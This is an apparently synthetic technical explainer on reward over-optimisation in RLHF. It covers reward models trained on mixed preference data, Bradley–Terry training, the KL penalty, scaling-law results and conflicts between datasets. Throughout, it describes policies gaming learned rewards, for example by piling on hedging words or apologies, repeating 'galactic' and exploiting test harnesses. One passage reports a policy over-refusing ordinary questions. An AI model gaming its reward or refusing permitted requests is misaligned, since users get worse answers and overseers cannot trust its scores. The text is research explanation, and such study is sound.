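# Reward over-optimisation in reward models trained on mixed preference data

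## How reward models are trained and what over-optimisation is

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to write answers that earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It lets developers train for qualities such as tact or clarity, which nobody can write down as a formula. Because the score only estimates those qualities, training against it for long enough can lead to over-optimisation, the stage at which the score still rises while the true quality of the answers falls.

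A reward model usually learns from comparisons across many kinds of task, and the people who make them weigh several qualities at once. Its single score must therefore represent correctness on a maths question, warmth in a chat and caution about a medicine. An answer that is strong on one quality and poor on another can score as high as a good answer, which gives the language model more errors to exploit.

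### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label that records which one a person preferred. OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, by having about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, for a dataset of about 33,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this method produces many pairs with little work.

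To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model and remove its last layer, which turns internal features into probabilities for the next word. In its place they put a head, a small output layer that returns one number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h is the list of features that the network beneath the head computes from them. The head only applies the weights w, one per feature, which set how much each feature counts towards the score.

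People supply choices and the network supplies scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

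Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.18, or 1.70. The strength of the correction to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that are already ranked correctly and confidently therefore hardly change the model.

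The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, the loss never compares answers to different prompts. A score of 4 for an essay and 1 for a bug fix therefore does not mean that the essay is the better piece of work. Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

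The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, which is not far below the limit set by human disagreement.

### Training against the score

The language model that trains to earn a high score is the policy. Its objective has two parts:

maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

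The second part is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over answers the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy assigns to an answer and the probability the starting model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat.

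Developers apply this penalty because a reward model learns from answers written by the starting model or one close to it. As the policy changes, its answers stop resembling that training data. The reward model's scores may not track quality on these out-of-distribution answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses as an idealised form of training. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 0.5, the 1.5-point gap in the example above multiplies the odds of A over B by e³, or about 20. If half a point of that gap was an error in the reward model, the error alone accounts for a factor of e, or about 2.7. Lowering β magnifies both errors and real differences.

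Developers use the reward model's score in one of several ways. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used to train InstructGPT, the policy generates an answer and another network predicts its score. PPO makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and the rest less likely, and it limits how much one update can change the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the forecasting network. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so an answer becomes more likely only if it scores above average. The original version of GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of 16.

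Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Researchers like the method because they can vary the optimisation pressure on the reward model without training anything.

### The experiment that measured over-optimisation

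By 2022 researchers had often seen policies go wrong when trained on a learned reward, but nobody had measured the effect carefully, because using human judges at every stage of training would have cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. Such a stand-in for true quality is called the gold reward.

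The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

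The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that they fitted to each proxy, the authors found that two short formulas described the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

Best-of-N: gold = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold = d × (a − b × log d)

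The constant a is the rate at which early optimisation improves the policy, and b is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so a policy at twice the best distance is no better than the one it started from. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) under natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before they ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the later results matched its predictions.

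Larger proxies did better. As the parameter count grew, b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the count, while in reinforcement learning the same value of a fitted every size. More data also helped. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, more comparisons raised gold scores and made their decline smaller, but a and b did not change in a regular way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not raise the gold score at all, whereas training on four times as much data raised it substantially.

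Two other results were unexpected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score also peaked at almost the same divergence, though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weak spots sooner. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run early would have, and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The authors caution that this last finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

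Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among answers whose proxy score is one point higher, true quality is then higher on average by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of quality, each extra proxy point brings two thirds of a point of real improvement. This fraction can be small but never negative, so this kind of noise reduces the benefit of optimisation but doesn't make it harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to failures outside the training distribution. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher, and the policy keeps adding words after they have stopped helping.

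Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores no longer track the intended goal. A developer who checks a reward model only on held-out pairs from the original data will not see the problem.

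In the synthetic design, the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that human judges would not make. The experiment also leaves out every case where labellers prefer an answer that only looks right. Lambert describes a check by Anthropic that stays closer to human data. Researchers split a set of preference pairs in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one model, but the check would still miss errors present throughout the labels.

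Aouad and colleagues returned to the question of data size in September 2026. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion, with up to 300,000 comparisons. They derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 nats.

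The measured peaks fit this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. But plain ln M reached 99.0%, so for that proxy the experiment gives much stronger evidence against fast growth than for one slow form over the other. The formula depends on the product pM, which is in effect the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. On this reading, a dataset with a tenth as many comparisons relevant to a coding question supports 2.3 fewer nats of optimisation on coding, regardless of its total size.

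### Preference reward models in 2026

Most of the reward used to train leading systems no longer comes from preference reward models. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as the standard for mathematics and code, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. These rewards hold up under much longer training, but Lambert notes that policies now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

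Many tasks have no such test. One alternative is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model, acting as judge, applies to each answer. The result depends strongly on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference reward models apply almost anywhere, but they need labelled comparisons and their scores are hard to interpret.

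Reward models remain in use for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, and policies still over-optimise them. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward rose steadily, but the policy's score on MindEval, an external benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the policy's replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. A policy trained on a reward model for short stories fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a writing benchmark, and nearly all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Benchmarks are also imperfect measures of quality, but a rising reward alongside a falling benchmark score matches the pattern that Gao and colleagues found with their gold model.

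### Mixed preference data

Mixed preference data are preference pairs pooled from several tasks, datasets, groups of people or qualities. InstructGPT's pairs were already mixed, and one reward model scored them all. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the customer prompts, open question answering 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and summarisation 4.2%. The rest were rewriting, classification and other tasks.

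Developers have good reasons to pool preference data from different categories. Human labels are expensive, and the threshold Gao and colleagues found suggests that a separate reward model for a small category could easily have too few comparisons to learn anything. A general assistant also receives requests that fit no category, and training on a broad mixture seems to help with these. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its training data.

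Pooling can also reduce over-optimisation directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, and a gold model labelled them. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds produced much better policies than those trained on only the latest round or a fixed-size sample. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round under every design they tried. However, one gold model labelled the comparisons from every policy, so the standard for a good answer was the same in every round.

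Human labels lack this consistency. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". The InstructGPT project ran into this problem early, when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in responses to potentially harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer the labeller chose, so it treats a choice of the more accurate answer the same way as a choice of the more obliging one.

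## What overlapping reward distributions are and when a policy can exploit them

A reward model's scores for good and bad answers to a prompt overlap when some bad answers score as high as some good ones, such as a charming but wrong answer that matches a curt but correct one. A policy trained on these scores may then learn to produce bad answers.

The word "overlap" can also describe two other situations, neither of which shows that the reward model confuses good answers with bad ones. Answers from different tasks, such as coding and poetry, may have scores in the same range. Some reward models also give each answer a spread of plausible scores instead of a single number, so the spreads of two answers may overlap.

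### Good and bad answers to one prompt

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the harmful kind of overlap with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and eight candidate answers, six correct and two wrong. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles with Juan Sebastián Cabal. It gives −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, so a wrong answer outscores a correct one. ArmoRM, another reward model, scores Sock above both Farah and Cabal.

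The overlap in Skywork V1's scores would do little harm here. The model still scores the correct answer above the wrong one in 11 of the 12 pairs, and every answer near the top of its range is correct. A policy trained on these scores would learn to name Djokovic or another real winner.

The exact solution to the training objective shows why the position of the overlap matters. For a bad and a good answer to the same prompt, it gives

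new odds of bad over good = old odds × e^((score of bad − score of good)/β)

If the bad answer scores lower than the good one, the odds of the policy giving it instead of the good one shrink as β falls. If the scores are equal, training leaves those odds unchanged, so the policy gets no better at choosing between the two. If the bad answer scores higher, the odds grow without limit as β approaches zero. A policy can therefore exploit an overlap when some bad answer scores higher than the good answers the policy could give instead.

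### Answers to different prompts

Because the loss depends only on gaps between answers to the same prompt, each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary offset. A constant c(x) added to the score of every answer to prompt x cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

A developer could add five points to the reward for every coding answer and subtract five from the reward for every poem without changing any predicted preference or the training loss, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise*. The pooled histogram, however, might change from one hump to two.

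The ideal policy does not change either. The constant multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by e^(c(x)/β), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes that factor. Best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt, so it picks the same winner. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which contains the constant, so the constant cancels. PPO subtracts a predicted score, so the constant disappears to the extent that the predicting network has learned it. Overlap between two tasks' histograms is therefore not a fault in itself, and moving the histograms apart would not make the policy safer.

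A difference in reward scale between tasks does affect the policy. Suppose a reward model separates typical good and bad answers by 3 points in coding and by 0.5 in poetry. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the good answer by e⁶ (about 400) for code and by e (about 2.7) for poems. The same KL coefficient therefore allows much stronger optimisation on code than on poetry, even if the two tasks have the same average score.

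Offsets matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to pick the best answers from a large dataset for further training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. With six different reward models, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

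The offsets in the original scores must therefore have carried some information about quality. This is surprising for the three models trained only on preference pairs, because their loss did not constrain the offsets. One of those three showed the largest drop. Presumably the network learns features of good answers that also apply across prompts.

This information did not transfer well to another dataset. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the dataset kept 26% to 35% of those in the other half, but 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2, a related dataset. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, but essentially none of the variation in human ratings. A developer who applied one cut-off to a mixture of both datasets could favour one of them for reasons that have little to do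 with quality.

Accuracy on preference pairs does not reveal this weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The model without the target ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

### Overlap between uncertain scores

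One can read the Bradley–Terry model as a model of uncertain scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case in which the difference between two answers' scores follows a logistic distribution centred on r(A) − r(B). The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that the difference is positive. On this reading, every pair has the same amount of randomness, whether or not labellers agree about the pair.

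*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the spread of possible scores vary between answers. Its model, PURM, has two output heads, which give each answer a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ. Together these define a normal distribution of possible scores. The difference between two answers' scores is then also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). To predict a preference, PURM samples many differences from this distribution and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over them.

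The training data contain no labels for uncertainty, so PURM has to learn the spread of each reward distribution, σ, from the preferences. Narrower distributions make the person's choice more probable when PURM ranks a pair correctly, but wider ones do so when it ranks the pair wrongly, because more of the sampled reward differences then favour that choice. Sun and colleagues therefore expect σ to grow where the model makes mistakes and shrink where it is reliable.

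They measure the overlap between two score distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the integral of the square root of the product of the two densities. It equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. For two normal distributions,

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The square root falls below 1 when the standard deviations differ, and the exponential falls as the gap between the means grows relative to the standard deviations. With means of 2 and 0, the coefficient is 0.61 if both standard deviations are 1, and 0.14 if both are 0.5.

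PURM measures its uncertainty about an answer as the answer's average coefficient with a large sample of other answers, up to the 10,000 most recent during training. PPO then trains on the mean score minus a multiple of this uncertainty. To test the method, Sun and colleagues pooled four preference datasets and split them in half. They trained the reward models on one half and scored the policies with another reward model trained on the other half. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, this score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, it peaked higher and began to fall after about 3,000 steps.

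With no penalty, PURM had only a slight advantage over the ordinary reward model, and the policy failed to learn a stable strategy when the penalty was ten times the chosen size. PURM's uncertainty rose as the researchers reversed more of the preference labels in the training data, then fell once they had reversed more than half, when the opposite preference had become the consistent one.

However, the coefficient is an odd measure of uncertainty about a single answer. PURM's loss depends on the means only through μ₁ − μ₂, so, like the Bradley–Terry loss, it leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. Yet PURM computes uncertainty by comparing answers across prompts, so adding a constant to all the means for one prompt would change the penalty but not the loss. The penalty would also be close to zero for an answer with a small σ and a mistaken score far above all the others, because its distribution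 would barely overlap with theirs.

The paper's printed code also differs from its formula. The formula takes the logarithm of the average probability, whereas the code averages the logarithms. In the code's version, a wider spread always increases the loss, even for a pair in the wrong order, so training would push every σ towards zero. If the experiments ran this code, the overlaps that Sun and colleagues measured probably depended mostly on the means and little on the learned spreads.

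### When one attribute compensates for another

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the prompt's offset, which both answers share, but not the differences in their attributes. If one answer is more accurate and the other sounds more careful, a single score has to weigh accuracy against apparent care. A policy can then make up for inaccuracy by sounding careful enough.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward model gives a correct answer 2.0 and a wrong answer 0, and adds 0.5 for each hedging word, such as "perhaps". It would learn that increment if labellers chose the version with one more hedging word 62% of the time. No answer in the training data has more than two hedging words, so correct answers there score between 2.0 and 3.0 and wrong ones between 0 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, and the reward model correctly ranks every held-out pair of a correct and a wrong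 answer.

Five hedging words always make an answer worse, but the reward model's training data contains no answers with that many. A wrong answer with five hedging words scores 2.5, half a point more than a correct answer with none.

The starting model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a plain wrong answer 69.9% of the time and a wrong answer with five hedging words 0.1% of the time. Multiplying each share by e^(score/β) and rescaling gives the best policy for each value of β:

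| β | Correct | Plain wrong | Wrong with five hedging words | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 1.92 | 1.0 |
| 0.315 | 98.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 66.9% | under 0.1% | 33.1% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 98.7% | 2.49 | 6.8 |

The average score rises with each row of the table, but the share of correct answers peaks at 98.0% at a β of about 0.315 and then collapses. At first, training mostly removes plain wrong answers, which the reward model scores properly. Once those are gone, training can raise the score further only by replacing correct answers with heavily hedged ones.

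Best-of-N sampling also becomes less accurate as N grows. With 16 draws, the highest-scoring answer is correct 98% of the time. With 1,000 draws, this falls to 37%, because at least one draw is usually a heavily hedged answer that scores highest. With 10,000 draws, it is close to zero.

The rarity of the hedged answers gives the correct ones limited protection. The correct answers start with odds of 300 to 1 over the hedged ones, but the hedged ones become more likely once e^(0.5/β) exceeds 300, which happens when β falls below about 0.088. If the hedged answers had been a thousand times rarer, this crossover would have moved only to about 0.040, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting odds.

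Real training is a little safer than this because a policy cannot reinforce an answer it never samples. With groups of 16, GRPO would sample a one-in-a-thousand answer about once in 60 groups and a one-in-a-million answer about once in 60,000. But the policy may reach the bad answer gradually. One or two hedging words already raise the score of a correct answer, so training makes hedging more common, and answers with four or five such words become more likely to be sampled.

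Policies do exploit rewards of this kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologising, and the training run collapsed. Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately caused a similar drift by mixing a stylistic reward with a reward for following instructions.

### From errors in the score to lost quality

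In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) work out how much true quality a policy loses by training on an imperfect score. They call the difference between the reward model's score and the gold reward the preference residual:

N(x, y) = reward model's score − gold reward

Because the reward model's score equals the gold reward plus N, the weight e^(score/β) splits into e^(gold/β) × e^(N/β). The policy that trains on the reward model is therefore the policy that would have trained on the gold reward, with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(N/β) and the results rescaled. Their Proposition 3 gives the resulting loss exactly. In an equivalent and slightly shorter form, it is

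loss in gold reward = −Cov(gold reward, e^(N/β) / E[e^(N/β)])

Here Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both over answers from the policy trained on the gold reward. The loss is large when the answers with the biggest positive errors are also the worst answers. Lowering β exponentially magnifies differences between the errors.

If the gold reward in the hedging example is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, the residual is 2.5 for the heavily hedged answers and 0 for the rest. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the hedged answers' weight by an extra factor of about 150, and the policy earns 0.016 points less gold reward than a policy trained on the gold reward. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.66 points. At β = 0.05, the extra factor is about 5 × 10²¹ and the loss is 1.97 points, out of a maximum of 2.

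Monteiro Paes and colleagues summarise the result as a loss that grows as the errors get larger and as β falls, but this does not follow from the formula in every case. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no effect, because of the invariance to prompt offsets. Errors that favour good answers raise the gold reward, because they act like a lower β. If five hedging words had brought the score of a wrong answer to 1.5 instead of 2.5, the residual would still have been large, but lowering β would have driven the share of correct answers towards 100%. The loss also cannot exceed the range of the gold reward, however large the exponential becomes.

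Proposition 3 compares two policies that start from the same model, use the same β and each reach the exact optimum for a given prompt. It also assumes a single gold reward, which is doubtful when several groups with different standards have labelled the data. Unlike the paper's theorem on averaging several reward models, it does not assume that the errors average out to zero.

Actual training falls short of the optimum. In the paper's safety experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest possible gain in the reward model's score was 2.76. Best-of-N reached 2.72, while the best GRPO run reached 2.12 and the best PPO run 2.08. The proposition should therefore describe best-of-N more closely than reinforcement learning. These experiments measured only the score that the policies trained on, so they do not test the predicted loss in gold reward.

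A small average error on the starting model's answers is only weak evidence that the loss will be small. In the hedging example, the root-mean-square residual is only 0.08 because 99.9% of answers have no error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss is at most the product of this residual, the standard deviation of the gold reward, and a factor that grows as β falls. For the example at β = 0.05, their bound is about 1,450 points, although the loss cannot exceed 2.

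### Offsets between clusters of answers

An offset shared by all the answers to a prompt is harmless, but one that applies to only some of them changes which answers the policy prefers. Bradley–Terry training can leave this second kind undetermined too. In an appendix, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show this with an example in which the answers to a prompt form two clusters, A and B, and labellers only compare answers within the same cluster. Adding M points to a perfect reward model's scores for cluster A and subtracting M from its scores for cluster B does not change the loss, however large M is, because both answers in each comparison shift by the same amount. The reward model still ranks the answers perfectly within each cluster, but its residual is now +M in cluster A and −M in cluster B.

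Policy training, however, depends on reward differences between the clusters. The shift multiplies the odds of an answer in A over an answer in B by e^(2M/β). With M = 0.25 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 150. If the better answers are in B, the policy will move away from them, and no check on pairs from the original data can detect the problem.

Clusters of this kind can arise easily in mixed preference data. A developer might collect one batch of answers from a model set up to be helpful and another from a model set up to refuse, then ask for comparisons only within each batch. Labellers might compare step-by-step solutions with each other to judge the logic, and short answers with each other to judge brevity. They might compare attempts to use a search tool with each other but never with an answer from memory. In each case, the data contain examples of how to do one thing well but no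 information about when to do it.

Sun and colleagues report behaviour that would fit this account. They pooled four datasets, one of which was about safety. By the end of training, the policy trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward refused to say how much alcohol a person can drink per day and lectured a user who asked how to get free clothes. An offset that favoured refusals too much would produce such answers, but the researchers did not look for one, and other errors in the reward could have the same effect.

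Strictly, the argument assumes that no comparison connects the clusters and that the reward model can shift one cluster without the other. A real network shares features between clusters, so it will learn some offset, which may even be sensible. Real datasets also tend to contain a few comparisons between clusters, but so few comparisons determine the offset only weakly.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how badly a reward model can score answers that are linked by few comparisons. In its example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the loss is lowest when its score is infinitely higher than the first answer's, and the policy converges on the third answer, even though its true reward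 is 0. In practice, training stops long before the gap between the scores becomes infinite, but it widens the gap until then.

Collecting more comparisons reduces the error in the fitted gap slowly. If labellers choose each of two answers about half the time, the standard error is roughly 2/√n after n comparisons, or about 0.2 points after a hundred. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.2 points multiplies the policy's odds of giving one answer over the other by e⁴, or about 55.

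Developers can prevent some of this by how they choose pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses pairs made up of the best of N answers and another answer drawn independently. With unlimited data and no ties, Bradley–Terry training on such pairs recovers the correct order of any two answers. Independent draws allow any answer to be compared with any other, so no cluster stays isolated. But someone must then be able to pick the best answer from a set that may include both refusals and helpful replies, a judgement that comparisons within clusters avoid.

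*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines connectivity, a measure of how well a dataset's comparisons link its answers. Connectivity is the smallest difference, measured on the training comparisons, between any two candidate reward models that disagree about the answers in a test set. It is zero for two clusters with no comparisons between them, because adding a constant to every score in one cluster changes the test scores but none of the score gaps in the training comparisons. The paper's upper limit on the error in the learned gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

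Pukdee and colleagues tested the measure on real data by training a linear head on each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each and fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter language model. They tested all four heads on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had connectivities of 3.3 and 0.85 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the heads trained on them had accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP, a more general dataset, had a connectivity of 15.1 and an accuracy of 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had a lower connectivity than SHP, 9.0, but the highest accuracy, 82.2%, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to larger gaps between its scores. This is modest evidence that connectivity predicts accuracy, because there are only four datasets, they also differ in subject matter, and the less connected of the two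 safety datasets did slightly better than the other.

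## One reward model trained on five preference datasets

Pooled datasets can conflict, with some preference pairs raising the score for a kind of answer and others lowering it. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this conflict in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on five public datasets, first separately and then together.

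Helpful and Harmless are the two halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Labellers chose the more helpful reply in Helpful and the less harmful one in Harmless, where most prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour. Oasst1 contains conversations from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The other two datasets are from OpenAI. WebGPT contains pairs of answers that draw on web searches, and Summarize contains pairs of summaries. The datasets range from 17,106 training pairs in WebGPT to 92,858 in Summarize.

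### One dataset against four

The first version of the study used Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and took 17,106 pairs from each dataset so that none would dominate. This table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each reward model scored the preferred answer higher:

| Trained on | Helpful | Harmless | Oasst1 | WebGPT | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
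| No preference data | 49.8 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 49.9 |
| Helpful | 66.8 | 35.9 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Harmless | 35.7 | 67.2 | 43.1 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| Oasst1 | 59.1 | 43.3 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 55.8 |
| WebGPT | 61.0 | 41.1 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 49.1 |
| Summarize | 60.1 | 42.6 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 58.4 |

Training on Helpful, Oasst1, WebGPT or Summarize mostly improved accuracy on the other three, and the conflict was between Harmless and these four. Zeng and colleagues introduce the results as evidence that training on any one dataset damages accuracy on the others, which is a broader claim than the results support.

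The conflict was severe enough that reversing every choice of the Harmless model would predict the Helpful labels 64.3% of the time, almost as well as the model trained on Helpful. An accuracy well below 50% means that the model's choices are informative about the labels but point the wrong way. A plausible cause is that refusals are often preferred in Harmless, while the other datasets favour replies that engage with the request.

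A single model trained on all five datasets scored 57.1% on Helpful and 52.6% on Harmless, about 10 and 15 points below the models trained on each dataset alone. Averaging the scores of the five separate models gave a lower result on Harmless, 44.9%, because the other four models' scores outweighed the Harmless model's. Training on the datasets one after another gave between 53.2% and 60.5% on Harmless, depending on where Harmless came in the sequence.

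### Over-rewarding

The separate models also differed in the size of the gap between their scores for the preferred and rejected answers. On the Harmless test pairs, training on Harmless shifted this gap in the opposite direction from training on any other dataset. The gaps from the other four models still had quite different means and spreads. Even when all five models ranked a pair correctly, some gave it a much larger gap than others.

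Zeng and colleagues use the term over-rewarding for scores that are too extreme. On the 2,352 Helpful test pairs, they found that a pooled model with 7 billion parameters gave 195 unusually large score gaps in the right direction, averaging 1.05 points, and 81 in the wrong direction, averaging 0.73 points. A policy can exploit errors like those 81.

### A shared reward and five drifts

To explain the conflict, Zeng and colleagues divide the pooled model's score into a shared reward, which reflects preferences common to all the datasets, and a drift for each dataset:

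r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + λ₁d₁(x, y) + … + λ₅d₅(x, y)

Here r* is the shared reward, d₁ to d₅ are the drifts, and the weights λ sum to one. Ordinary training widens the gap between two answers' scores whether it comes from the shared reward or the drifts, so it enlarges both.

This division is not unique. Adding any function to r* and subtracting it from all five drifts leaves every score unchanged, so the preference data cannot reveal the drifts themselves. The formula is better read as motivation for the training method, MORE (multi-objective reward learning), which adjusts the datasets' weights at every update:

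1. Draw 16 preference pairs from each of the five datasets.
2. For each dataset, compute the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the head's weights. This is the direction in which changing those weights raises the loss fastest. The first version of MORE averages it with gradients from earlier batches to make it steadier.
3. Choose five dataset weights, none of them negative and summing to one, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible.
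4. Update the whole network on the five losses, multiplied by these weights.

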